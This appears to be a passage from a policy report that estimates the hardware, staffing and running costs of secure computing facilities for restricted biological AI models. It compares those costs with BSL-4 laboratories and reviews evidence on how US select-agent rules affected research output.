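The size of a closed frontier model is usually secret, but the largest open-weight models give some idea. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. In a compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights occupy 0.8 terabytes. SemiAnalysis runs that model on B200 servers and on much larger systems that join 72 chips in one rack.

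One B200 server is therefore a plausible minimum. A facility that needed to serve many users quickly, or to run a larger closed model, would probably buy a rack. Tom's Hardware reports prices of $2.8–3.4 million for an older rack, the GB200. The GB300, which Nvidia designed for running models, costs $6–6.5 million, and the newest rack, Vera Rubin, costs $5–7 million. The central estimate is one GB300 rack at $6.3 million.

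This is about a sixth of the price of the training cluster's servers, because the model's developer has already paid to train it. But the developer of a closed model would have to agree to put its weights in someone else's building, and might well insist on stricter security than biologists would choose for their own models.

### The price of isolation

Dedicated machines are the first extra expense in both versions. On a shared cloud, a scientist pays for a machine only by the hour, and other customers use it the rest of the time. Amazon's cloud service charges $39.80 an hour for a server with eight H200s, after a 15% increase reported in *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* (2026). Reserving that server for a year at this rate would cost about $349,000, roughly the price of buying one. A tier that needs its machines permanently should therefore buy them or negotiate a long contract.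 The estimate assumes purchase for both versions, which also avoids any premium for a government-only cloud region. In the monitored version, the servers are in an existing data centre, and its rent is a running cost.

Encrypted processing is the confidential computing listed at BDL-3 and BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it needs specialised hardware and adds cost and complexity. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips have the feature built in, so most of the expense probably comes from slower processing and engineering work. The estimate includes 10% of the server price for encrypted processing and another 20% for networking, storage and installation. Both percentages are assumptions.

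Spare equipment matters most in the sealed version, which cannot rent a replacement over the network when a machine fails. A training cluster can restart from its last saved state, so 5% extra servers should be enough. One spare server would be enough for the smallest facility. If a facility has only one rack, a failure stops all work, and a complete duplicate costs another $6.3 million.

The sealed version also needs guarded rooms, perhaps with metal shielding. Computers give off faint radio signals, and a well-equipped spy nearby can sometimes recover information from those signals. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that standards for unclassified data centres rarely recommend enough protection against this.

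BSL-4 laboratories give a rough price range for such rooms. The Gandhinagar laboratory comes to about $3,700 per square metre, and replacing Geelong would cost about $45,000 per square metre. A computing room does not need Geelong's air filters or waste treatment, so it should cost well below what Geelong would. The central estimate is $15,000 per square metre, with 500 m² for the training cluster and 200 m² for each of the other two facilities, including desks for visiting scientists. The estimate also includes $10 million per megawatt of capacity for a dedicated power supply and cooling, assuming 12 kilowatts for each eight-chip server and 160 kilowatts for each rack.

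Together, these assumptions give the central estimate, in millions of dollars:

| Item | Running and adapting existing models | Training a large genome model | Hosting a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers or rack | 1.5 | 36.5 | 6.3 |
| Networking, storage and installation | 0.3 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Encrypted processing | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| **Monitored version** | **1.9** | **47.4** | **8.2** |
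| Spare equipment | 0.4 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Power and cooling | 0.6 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| Guarded, shielded rooms | 3.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| **Sealed version** | **5.9** | **72.7** | **20.7** |

Isolation triples the capital cost of the smallest facility but raises the training cluster's by only about half. A guarded entrance and an inspection room cost about the same for five servers as for a hundred.

### Protection against a hostile state

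The strictest published requirements for protecting model weights go further than the sealed version. In a 2024 report for RAND, a research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals or malicious insiders. Security level 5 (SL5) is for a system that the most capable states have made a top-priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for that level.

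There seems to be no established price for a facility at any of the five levels, and the highest, SL5, may not yet have been built for AI. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were only finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5, which suggests that companies cannot yet buy it. Official guidance is also unfinished. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July. The agenda for its workshop that month (NIST, 2026) lists separate presentations on SL5, a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework.

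Some SL5 measures would be cheap but would protect biological models poorly. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief who has defeated every other control still needs a long time to copy them. At one megabit per second, copying DeepSeek V4 Pro would take 74 days and copying the larger version of Evo 2 about a week. Copying RoseTTAFold, which has 130 million parameters, would take 35 minutes at two bytes per parameter. Operators of a biological tier would have to rely on other controls or set a far lower limit, which would also slow the release of legitimate results.

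The estimates here do not include the research needed to design and test those controls. If a government decided that the top tier must withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, even the high estimates below could be too low.

### The cost of idle machines

All these prices assume that somebody uses what the facility buys. An H100 server at $285,000, paid off over four years at 5% interest, has an annualised cost of about $80,000. That is $1.15 for each hour of each chip, before electricity and staff. Dividing by utilisation, the share of those hours in which a chip is working, gives the cost of an hour that someone uses:

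- at 80% utilisation, $1.43;
- at 20% utilisation, $5.73.

The less busy machine costs four times as much per hour of use. Renting an H100 at $2.82 an hour is cheaper than owning one that sits idle more than about 59% of the time.

Isolation has a smaller effect once its cost is spread over the life of the assets, because rooms and power supplies last much longer than chips. If they last 20 years, the sealed version costs about 1.2 times as much per year as the monitored version for the training cluster, 1.7 times for the smallest facility and 2.0 times for the frontier model. Low utilisation has a larger, fourfold effect, and the two effects multiply. A sealed small facility at 20% utilisation would cost almost seven times as much per used hour as a monitored one at 80%.

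The hardware would probably also be underused, because few scientists would qualify for a top tier. Suppose 30 of them each need an eight-chip server for 100 hours a year. The four servers in the central estimate would have an annualised cost of about $540,000 and be busy less than 9% of the time. Renting the same hours from Amazon would cost about $120,000. Two servers might be enough, but only if the scientists were willing to queue. A training cluster that trains one large model a year in 90 days, and does nothing else, is idle three-quarters of the time.

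The monitored version can handle idle time better, because a cloud company could set aside isolated machines when a project begins, then wipe them and return them to other customers when it ends. The saving depends on finding machines when they are needed, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that clusters are hard to rent in the current market. The sealed version cannot lend its spare hours to outsiders without letting them into the facility. It could share those hours with other secure work on the same site, which is a strong reason to put it at a national laboratory instead of building it alone.

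### Low, central and high estimates

The low estimates are based on small or fast hardware and include nothing for encrypted processing. One H100 server is enough for existing models, and one B200 server is enough for an open-weight frontier model. The training estimate is based on 35% efficiency and B200s that work twice as fast as H100s, which reduces the cluster to 52 servers. The sealed version occupies rooms at an existing secure site with spare power, and the rooms cost the same per square metre as Gandhinagar.

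The high estimates assume eight H200 servers for existing models, a training cluster of 2,048 H100s (the number used to train Evo 2), and four Vera Rubin racks for a frontier model. All hardware is priced at the top of its range. The sealed version is a new building at Geelong's price, with its own power supply. It includes a duplicate of every server or rack in the two smaller facilities and of a tenth of the servers in the training cluster.

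| Facility | Low | Central | High | Assumption that moves the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models, monitored | $0.3 million | $1.9 million | $4.4 million | How many scientists work at once |
| Existing models, sealed | $1.3 million | $5.9 million | $19 million | Price of the guarded rooms |
| Training, monitored | $25 million | $47 million | $106 million | Efficiency of the training run |
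| Training, sealed | $28 million | $73 million | $171 million | Efficiency, followed by whether the site has spare power |
| Frontier model, monitored | $0.5 million | $8.2 million | $36 million | Size of the model and number of users |
| Frontier model, sealed | $1.6 million | $21 million | $86 million | Number of racks, each with a duplicate |

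## Staff, running costs and the total beside a BSL-4 laboratory

The hardware for the smallest monitored facility would cost about $540,000 a year, but the staff would cost several times as much. Staff would have to watch for intruders, vet users and check results even if only a few dozen scientists ever logged in. In a large facility, chips would be the main cost.

### The posts each version needs

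Health data platforms provide a starting list of staff roles. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, names a custodian who grants access to the data, a provider who maintains the platform, an administrator who runs it day to day, a developer, and a data engineer who may also check outputs. A top tier would add security monitoring, closer vetting and, in the sealed version, guards.

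Posts that someone must fill day and night are the expensive ones. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them after holidays, sickness and training:

8,760 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 5.2

Staffing one monitoring desk or one guarded door therefore takes about five people. The staffing estimate below is for a facility with 30 users, the number used earlier to work out how busy the machines would be.

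| Post | Monitored version | Sealed version |
|---|---|---|
| System administrators and developers | 4 | 6 |
| Security monitoring, day and night | 5 | 5 |
| Vetting of users and projects | 1 | 2 |
| Output checkers with biosecurity training | 4 | 4 |
| Inspectors of incoming and outgoing media | 0 | 2 |
| User support | 2 | 2 |
| Management and legal work | 2 | 2 |
| Power and cooling engineers | 0 | 2 |
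| Guards, day and night | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **18** | **35** |

In the monitored version, the data centre supplies the guards and power engineers, and the rent covers their wages. The sealed version needs more administrators because nobody can repair the system remotely.

Vetting should be a small job. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS) last counted, its Secure Research Service, one of the UK's largest trusted research environments (TREs), had 868 current projects, 254 of which had started in the previous 12 months. With one project per user and the same turnover, a tier with 30 users would start about nine projects a year, so one officer could spend weeks vetting each.

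Legal work may take a long time even when there are few users. A small foundation that shares biological datasets for training AI models told Carter and Butchello that it had spent significant time and legal fees on access terms, because no single licence suited all the contributors. Another small organisation expected to pay lawyers for data use agreements and advice on export controls. Several interviewees wanted standard templates, which would reduce these costs.

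Pay is the weakest part of the estimate because no published pay scale covers these jobs. If each specialist costs $200,000 a year and each guard $100,000, including benefits and overheads, staff cost $3.6 million a year for the monitored version and $6.0 million for the sealed version. If cleared specialists cost $300,000 each, the monitored version's staff costs rise to $5.4 million.

### Output checking as a queue

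Output checkers affect both the budget and the scientists' time, because scientists can't use a result until it has been checked. The number of checkers needed depends on how many requests arrive and how long each check takes.

OpenSAFELY, the English health platform, has published both figures. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with the monthly number rising from fewer than 10 to more than 40. Reviewers timed 75 of their checks, of which about 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% less than 30. Taking the midpoint of each band gives an average of about 12 minutes, so 40 requests a month would occupy one reviewer for about eight hours. But only 49% of requests received a response within two days, and 91% within seven. Most of the delay was probably the wait for a reviewer to become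 free.

Biological outputs would probably take much longer to check. Health platforms can apply simple rules, such as rejecting any table cell that describes too few patients. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 TRE operators, of whom seven set the minimum at five people and two at ten. Checkers could not use such a rule to judge whether a new protein sequence would make a virus more dangerous. They would also have to look for hidden material, as health platforms already do, because a dishonest user can put data in white text on a white page or hide them in a program.

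Software may eventually reduce the work, but none of the operators believed it could yet replace people. They were most worried about AI models, whose weights can contain data that is very hard to detect. Five of the 22 allowed users to export models and eight prohibited it. A top tier avoids the hardest case by keeping the weights inside, though users would still want to take out scripts and large files of designs. DARE UK's *SOAR* describes a later 14-month trial in which ONS used a semi-automated tool on its own service. Before that, two independent checkers reviewed every output by hand. DARE UK's *SACRO* calls this common arrangement a significant expense for operators and a possible bottleneck for researchers.

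A simple queueing formula shows when the bottleneck appears. Suppose each of the 30 scientists submits a request every two weeks, which makes 15 a week, and two checkers each spend two hours on every request. Both figures are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured them for biological designs. A checker who works 1,700 hours a year has about 33 hours a week:

share of time busy = 15 × 2 ÷ 33 ≈ 91%

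average wait = hours per check × share busy ÷ (1 − share busy) = 2 × 0.91 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 20 hours

That is 20 working hours, or about three days, before a check begins. The formula holds when requests arrive at random and vary widely in length. A standard extension covers several pairs of checkers working from one queue.

| Time per check | Requests per week | Pairs of checkers | Share of time busy | Average wait in working hours |
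|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 15 | 1 | 9% | Almost none |
| 2 hours | 15 | 1 | 91% | 20 |
| 2 hours | 16 | 1 | 97% | 64 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 2 | 45% | 0.5 |
| 8 hours | 15 | 4 | 91% | 18 |
| 8 hours | 15 | 5 | 73% | 2.5 |

With a single pair, one more request a week would lengthen the average wait from three days to about two weeks. At 17 requests a week, the pair could never catch up. The central estimate therefore includes two pairs, even though they would be busy less than half the time. The second pair costs $400,000 a year, or about $510 per request, and nearly eliminates the queue. It could spend its spare hours following up suspicious activity or training users.

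Platforms already in operation are under the same strain. An ONS notice allows five working days to handle an output request, but the count restarts whenever a researcher answers a staff query. During a period of high demand, ONS asked researchers to allow at least ten working days. According to HIC's *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*, the University of Dundee's platform handles simple requests in one to three days and treats AI-related ones as more complex. Almost all requests to a top tier would be complex.

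### What existing secure platforms spend

Published budgets offer a check on the staffing estimate. For its *Secure Data Environment Survey* (2024), Understanding Patient Data, a British organisation that explains the use of health records, asked the main UK platforms what they cost. SAIL Databank, which holds records for the population of Wales, had about £4.5 million in core funding for 2020 to 2025, or £0.9 million a year ($1.2 million at $1.33 to the pound). OpenSAFELY had spent £8–9 million since 2020, or roughly £2 million a year ($2.7–3.0 million).

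The monitored version's staff bill of $3.6 million is somewhat above both, which seems plausible because neither health platform is meant to keep out a hostile state or judge whether a protein is dangerous. The comparison is weak evidence, however. Understanding Patient Data warned readers not to compare the platforms with one another, because they differ in size, technology and staffing and interpreted the funding question differently. SAIL's core funding may also leave out money that individual projects brought in.

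The larger sums in the survey cover much larger operations. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, gave about £20 million for UK Biobank's platform, or about £1,100 for each of UK Biobank's more than 18,000 approved researchers. NHS England's £175 million programme paid for a national environment, 11 regional ones and other activities. A top tier could not spread its costs over nearly as many users.

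Charges to individual projects point to a similar level of spending. The Alan Turing Institute's *Project costing* lists monthly charges for a long-running project of £550 for support and about £540 for basic cloud infrastructure, or about £13,000 a year. OpenSAFELY's yearly spending averages £13,000–14,500 per project, based on the 155 projects it had in 2024. The match is partly coincidental, because the Turing charge recovers only part of the support costs and excludes the machines that do the analysis.

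### Putting chips and buildings on the same footing

Purchase prices are a poor way to compare a computing facility with a laboratory. Chips become obsolete in a few years, while a building can last for decades. Annualised cost corrects for this by spreading the price over the asset's life, with interest, as a loan does. At an interest rate *r* over *n* years:

yearly cost = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

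At 5% interest, $100 million of chips that last five years cost about $23 million a year. A $100 million building that lasts 40 years costs about $5.8 million a year, a quarter as much.

The totals below use the hardware estimate's assumed lifetimes of four years for chips and 20 years for computing rooms and power supplies. They use 40 years for laboratories because the Geelong laboratory opened in 1985 and is now undergoing a major refit.

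Replacing Geelong would cost about nine times as much as buying the sealed training facility ($665 million against $73 million), but Geelong's annualised cost is only about two and a half times as high ($39 million against $16 million).

### The yearly total

The remaining costs are power, rent and upkeep, and the rates used for them are all assumptions. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 30% for cooling. The monitored version rents data-centre capacity at $200 a month per kilowatt. Repairs and software cost 5% of the purchase price each year. The training cluster has four more engineers than the other facilities. The figures are central estimates in millions of dollars a year.

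| Facility | Hardware and rooms | Power and rent | Upkeep | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models, monitored | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.6 | **4.4** |
| Existing models, sealed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.0 | **7.3** |
| Training, monitored | 13.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 | **25.6** |
| Training, sealed | 15.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.8 | **27.9** |
| Frontier model, monitored | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | **6.9** |
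| Frontier model, sealed | 4.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 | **11.8** |

Staff account for about four-fifths of the total cost in both versions of the smallest facility. Idle chips therefore matter little there, although they looked wasteful when hardware was the only cost counted. A funder would save more by sharing the monitoring desk with another secure platform than by buying fewer servers.

Sealing the smallest facility raises its yearly cost by about two-thirds, but sealing the training cluster adds only 9%. One reason is that the monitored cluster's costs include $3.7 million a year in commercial rent, whereas the sealed cluster's rooms are owned and financed at 5%. If a public data centre hosted the monitored cluster cheaply, sealing would add more than 9%.

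The annual cost of even the smallest facility varies widely. The monitored version costs about $2.3 million a year if it shares monitoring with its host institution, employs one pair of checkers and has hardware costs at the low estimate. It costs $6.6 million with five pairs of checkers and hardware costs at the high estimate. The sealed version costs about $3.5–11 million a year under the corresponding assumptions, though the low figure also assumes that the site already has guards and power engineers.

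These totals also leave out costs to universities. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the lead scientist classify each project's data before collecting them, and that an institutional or regional committee review the decision. In a framework for biodefence policy, Berger (2018) argues that adding up direct compliance costs underestimates the consequences, because even a small cost in money or time can conflict with an institution's other responsibilities and lead it to give up regulated work.

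### The comparison with a BSL-4 laboratory

The comparison has opposite results for Geelong and Gandhinagar, the two laboratories with the most usable building costs. Spread over 40 years, Geelong's replacement cost is $39 million a year, and its technical upkeep adds about $7 million a year in today's money. Gandhinagar's budget comes to $2.3 million a year. Its running cost does not seem to be public, but upkeep at Geelong's ratio of 1% of the building's price would add $0.4 million a year.

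| Facility | Purchase price | Cost per year | Cost per user per year, with 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier for existing models, monitored | $1.9 million | $4.4 million | $147,000 |
| Tier for existing models, sealed | $5.9 million | $7.3 million | $243,000 |
| Tier for training, monitored | $47 million | $26 million | $850,000 |
| Tier for training, sealed | $73 million | $28 million | $930,000 |
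| Geelong, whole laboratory | $665 million | $45 million | Number of users unknown |
| Gandhinagar, whole laboratory | $40 million | $2.7 million | Number of users unknown |

The sealed version for existing models costs about a sixth as much per year as Geelong and nearly three times as much as Gandhinagar, but neither ratio is very informative. Most of Geelong's price is for work at lower containment levels, and its upkeep figure excludes most government spending on the site. Gandhinagar's figure reflects Indian construction costs, while the tier's staff earn American salaries, so the tier would also be cheaper in India.

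The cost per user depends as much on the number of users as on the choice of laboratory. Geelong would need about 190 users to match the sealed tier's cost of $243,000 per user, and Gandhinagar would need 11. The sealed tier's cost per user would fall steeply if it had more users. With 300 users, eight servers, 11 pairs of checkers and six more vetting and support staff, the monitored version would cost about $10 million a year, or $33,000 per user.

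The fairest comparison is between two 30-user facilities added to sites that already have guards, power and engineers. It excludes these shared services from both totals. The computing facility is the sealed room for existing models. Without the guards, the monitoring desk and the power engineers, it needs 18 staff and costs about $4.9 million a year. The laboratory is a 200 m² BSL-4 suite, close to the middle of the range for real laboratories. Based on Geelong's weighted figures, the suite would cost about $48 million, or $2.8 million a year. Upkeep at the benchmark rate adds $0.7 million a year, and five safety and training staff at the tier's rate of pay would bring the annual total to $4.5 million.

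| Addition to an existing site | Purchase price | Cost per year | Cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room for existing models | $5.9 million | $4.9 million | $163,000 |
| BSL-4 suite of 200 m² | $48 million | $4.5 million | $150,000 |

The BSL-4 suite costs eight times as much to build as the sealed room, but their yearly costs are almost equal because most of the sealed room's money goes on people rather than the building. This comparison is uncertain, since the suite's price rests on a rough weighting of floor area and its staff of five is a guess. Either yearly figure could easily be wrong by half. Even so, it makes sense to expect a small sealed tier to cost a few million dollars a year, much like a BSL-4 suite.

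A sealed training cluster costs about $28 million a year, roughly six times as much as the suite. About half of the $28 million pays for chips and related equipment that need replacing every four years, and BSL-4 laboratories have no comparable expense.

Funders would usually have to pay for the top tier as well as a laboratory, because a scientist who designs a protein in the tier still has to test it in a laboratory, perhaps one at BSL-4.

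### Who would pay

Governments would probably have to pay most of the cost. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money for construction, so that small laboratories can comply with the rules, and suggest usage fees for operations. If each of the 30 users paid the Alan Turing Institute's £13,000 a year, the income would be about $520,000, or 12% of the cost of the cheapest central version. Each user would have to pay $147,000 to cover the full cost.

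Some health platforms recover their costs. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds records from British general practices, charges licence fees meant to cover the full cost of its service, including the £4.5 million it had spent on a TRE by 2024. But it sells access to data on almost 30% of the UK population, and the top tier would have far fewer users. High fees would also hurt the people public funding is supposed to help. One participant in the project that Carter and Butchello describe thought access should be free or cheap for every legitimate user, and the framework calls for funders to offer hosting at low or no cost to developers who manage access properly.

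*TRE sustainability and operations* (RSE TRE Community, 2023), a set of notes from a workshop for people who run such platforms, mentions grants of three to five years for specific projects and a worry about providing a service without controlling its budget. A top tier would need a permanent budget, as BSL-4 laboratories do, because it could hardly dismiss its guards or monitoring staff between grants while the weights were still on its machines.

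A national laboratory would be a natural host, since it already has much of the staff and security. But Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that some foreign scientists would find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. One said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Each user who stayed away would raise the cost for the rest, because the platform would still need most of its staff.

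## What access restrictions have done to research output

The yearly totals for a top tier leave out the time scientists would lose and the research they would drop. Nobody can measure either for a facility that does not exist, but US rules on dangerous pathogens offer some evidence. The United States has restricted access to these pathogens since 1997 and tightened the rules sharply after the attacks of 2001. Research on them then grew, but each published paper cost several times more than before. It is uncertain how much of the increase came from the rules, and a good part of it probably had other causes.

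### The laws of 2001 and 2002

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that US law allows only registered institutions and vetted people to possess and use. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a man with ties to a white supremacist group, opened an account with a culture collection by faxing false information on a forged letterhead, then ordered plague bacteria by telephone. No law at the time prohibited him from acquiring them (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Congress responded in 1996, but the resulting regulation covered only laboratories that shipped or received the agents. While investigating the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory holding the bacterium, but the list it received was probably incomplete.

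The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register and their staff to pass a security check. At the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 people had approval. Scientists had previously held these pathogens with few formalities. The two acts confined the pathogens to registered places and vetted users, which is roughly what a top tier would do with models.

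### The study of anthrax and Ebola papers

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research published before and after 2002 on *Bacillus anthracis*, the anthrax bacterium, and on Ebola virus. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent. Anything that affected all of microbiology should have affected *Klebsiella* research too, so a change confined to anthrax and Ebola research would point to the laws as the cause.

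The team excluded papers that the laws could not have affected, such as review articles, and separated work that needed live, virulent pathogens from work that did not. For each pathogen, they counted papers, authors, newcomers, departures and links between organisations. They took funding figures from two databases, one run by NIH and one by RAND, and calculated the number of papers per dollar. They also telephoned researchers to ask whether the results matched their experience.

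By most counts, the field was healthy. The number of papers published each year rose markedly after 2002, and more people and organisations contributed. Research spread out, although the authors had expected it to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions. Military laboratories also collaborated more on work with live pathogens.

Papers with both US and foreign authors became more common for Ebola. They became rarer for anthrax, but only in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which the laws restricted least. The study's leader, Elizabeth Casman, went further than this published finding when she told the magazine The Scientist that the laws had inhibited collaboration between US and foreign authors (Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*).

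Dias and colleagues found two negative effects. Authors left the anthrax and Ebola fields faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some of them may have been graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. Papers per dollar also fell, which Dias and colleagues considered the most striking result. CIDRAP's *'Select agent' regulations may have boosted cost of research* (2010) and Morse's review give the same figures for this decline. The remaining columns are calculated from those figures.

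| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5-fold |

### How much of the rise the laws caused

Dias and colleagues describe a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. Moseman's *Study*, in Discover magazine, put the increase for anthrax at five to six times. Neither figure accounts for the rise of about 50% in the cost of *Klebsiella* papers, which occurred without any new law. Adjusting for that rise leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and only a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

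Increased funding is the main rival explanation. After the anthrax letters, the federal government released billions of dollars for bioterrorism research, an amount Miller's *Bioterrorism Research* called unprecedented, and some scientists worried at the time that much of it would be wasted. The table's figures imply that funding grew more than 5.7-fold, because the number of anthrax papers rose while papers per dollar fell to less than a fifth of the earlier level.

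A surge of that size lowers papers per dollar for a while even if nothing else changes, because papers appear years after the grants that pay for them. Suppose the lag is three years and funding jumps tenfold at once. For three years there are as many papers as before and ten times the money, so papers per dollar fall to a tenth of the old level. Then the new papers arrive and the ratio recovers. Over six years the average is:

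(3 × 0.1 + 3 × 1) ÷ 6 = 55% of the old level

This average cannot fall below 50%, however large the jump. The Ebola figure fell to 43% of its old level, or 66% after allowing for *Klebsiella*, so the lag could account for most or all of the change. The anthrax figure fell to 18%, or 27% with the same allowance, which is more than a single jump can explain. Funding that kept rising every year could explain more of it. The lag and the six-year period are assumptions, but the calculation shows that the Ebola result is weak evidence against the laws.

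Even after the lag has passed, each extra dollar may buy fewer papers. NIH's budget doubled around the turn of the century, and *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, an essay in The Scientist, looked for a matching jump in output. US laboratories published more biomedical papers from 1999 to 2004, but so did laboratories abroad whose budgets had not doubled. The count is rough because it relied on searches for words such as "biology" and "neuron", but it suggests that papers per dollar were falling in fields with no select agents.

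Morse, who worked at CDC and helped design the original regulations, adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Animal experiments at BSL-3 and BSL-4 are expensive, and the price of laboratory animals had risen. Universities were also moving more of their scientists' salaries onto research grants. Biodefence spending is also hard to separate from other spending. Sell and Watson (2013) put the US civilian biodefence budget for 2014 at $6.69 billion, 88% of which went to programmes that also had other goals. If scientists began to mention anthrax in their grant applications because funders wanted it, the databases would show a larger surge than actually occurred.

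Anthrax and Ebola research came under the same laws, yet the cost per paper rose far more for anthrax. Funding could explain the difference if anthrax, the agent used in the letter attacks, received the larger increase. The laws could also explain it, because Ebola researchers already worked at BSL-4 with strict entry controls, so the new rules changed less for them.

Some of the rise was surely real. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for the security upgrades the rules required. Some of Casman's interviewees said their work now took twice as long. Dias and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their data, and the fivefold figure is best treated as an upper limit on the laws' effect.

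### Case studies of delay and withdrawal

A count of papers does not show how researchers spent their time. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues asked researchers, safety officers, diagnostic laboratories and drug companies how later rules had burdened them. The case studies cover the 2012 and 2017 updates to the select agent regulations and a separate policy on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone else could misuse.

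New staff had to wait for the FBI to clear them, which took one to a few months for US citizens and much longer for many foreigners, whose records are harder to obtain. Until then, a colleague with clearance had to escort them everywhere near the pathogens. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreign scientists because they could not afford to pay people who were unable to work. Grants made the problem worse because the money comes with deadlines and holders can carry only a limited part of it into the next year.

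Waits were even longer at the US Army's laboratory in Maryland, which applies its own rules. Lisa Hensley, a virologist there, told Grant that in 1998 she was cleared for the BSL-4 laboratory in about a month. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months to enter even a BSL-3 laboratory for training.

Samples could also be slow to leave containment. From 2017, laboratories had to prove that their method of killing a pathogen worked before they could treat a sample as harmless. Validation cost from about $100,000 for two low-risk agents to several million dollars for a large collection, paid from research budgets. It took weeks for bacteria, but nearly a year after the rule began, several virus laboratories still had no approved method. Their scientists could not take samples out of the BSL-3 suite for follow-up experiments.

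The paperwork was permanent, and one researcher estimated that it took as much as 20–25% of his time. Graduate degrees that involved select agents took one to two years longer than average.

When the government added the original SARS coronavirus to the list in 2012, many researchers closed their programmes on it and worked on unregulated pathogens instead. Seven years later a close relative of that virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and nobody appears to have estimated what the abandoned programmes would have contributed. Scientists could similarly abandon work built around a popular AI model if a regulator later moved that model into a top tier.

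Scientists may keep small amounts of botulinum toxin without select agent registration, but the dual-use policy covered those amounts too. At one university, five of ten investigators gave up the toxin because of the policy, and at another, nine of ten did. Most had used it only as a tool, so they looked for a substitute or changed their experiments. Safety staff guessed that so many gave it up because they were less familiar with security rules than select agent researchers were. Many potential users of a top tier for biological AI models would be computational biologists, who may be just as unfamiliar with such rules.

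Institutions also left the select agent programme, 27 in 2015 and 16 in 2016. The total fell from 291 to 276 during 2016, so almost none can have joined that year. The official reasons for leaving include avoiding paperwork, changing research focus and transferring work elsewhere, so the withdrawals cannot all be attributed to the rules. Berger and colleagues report that several universities that had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years kept hiring people to study unregulated BSL-3 organisms such as the tuberculosis bacterium. This suggests that the rules, rather than the general cost of high containment, deterred the universities.

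This work draws on conversations with a small number of people and does not establish how common any of the problems were. It presents the cases as illustrations and does not total the losses, because hardly any figures exist for abandoned research or lost skills. People with a grievance may also have been readier to talk.

The case studies seem to contradict Dias and colleagues, who found that newcomers were entering the field and the number of institutions was growing. The most likely reason is that their study covers an earlier period of heavy funding, which attracted more people than the rules drove away. Berger and colleagues describe a later period, when the rules were stricter and most institutions received no federal money to comply with them. A top tier introduced without new research funding would probably resemble the later period.

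### Secure data centres for economists

Pathogen laboratories differ from computers, and the closest evidence from computing comes from economics. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records on people and firms in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which are guarded rooms at universities and other sites. These centers have much in common with the sealed version, including vetting and in-person access.

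The centres opened in different cities in different years, which let Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, compare economists who had gained access nearby with those who had not yet done so. A local centre led to more use of confidential data and more articles in leading journals. Another version of the paper also reports more citations in policy documents. Economists who never used the data benefited too, since they took up topics and methods from colleagues who had.

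So a strict environment can be productive. But the economists were gaining access to records they could otherwise have used only by travelling, or not at all. The result applies to a top tier that opens up data or models that would otherwise be unavailable. It provides little evidence about the effect of restricting a model to a guarded room when scientists can already download it, because the comparison there is with open access.

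The study also shows that distance matters. Opening a nearby centre raises output, so having only a distant one must have held it down. According to *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021), researchers who want tax records go through extensive clearance and may then have to use a secure site hundreds of miles away. A single sealed facility for the whole country would put most of its users in that position.

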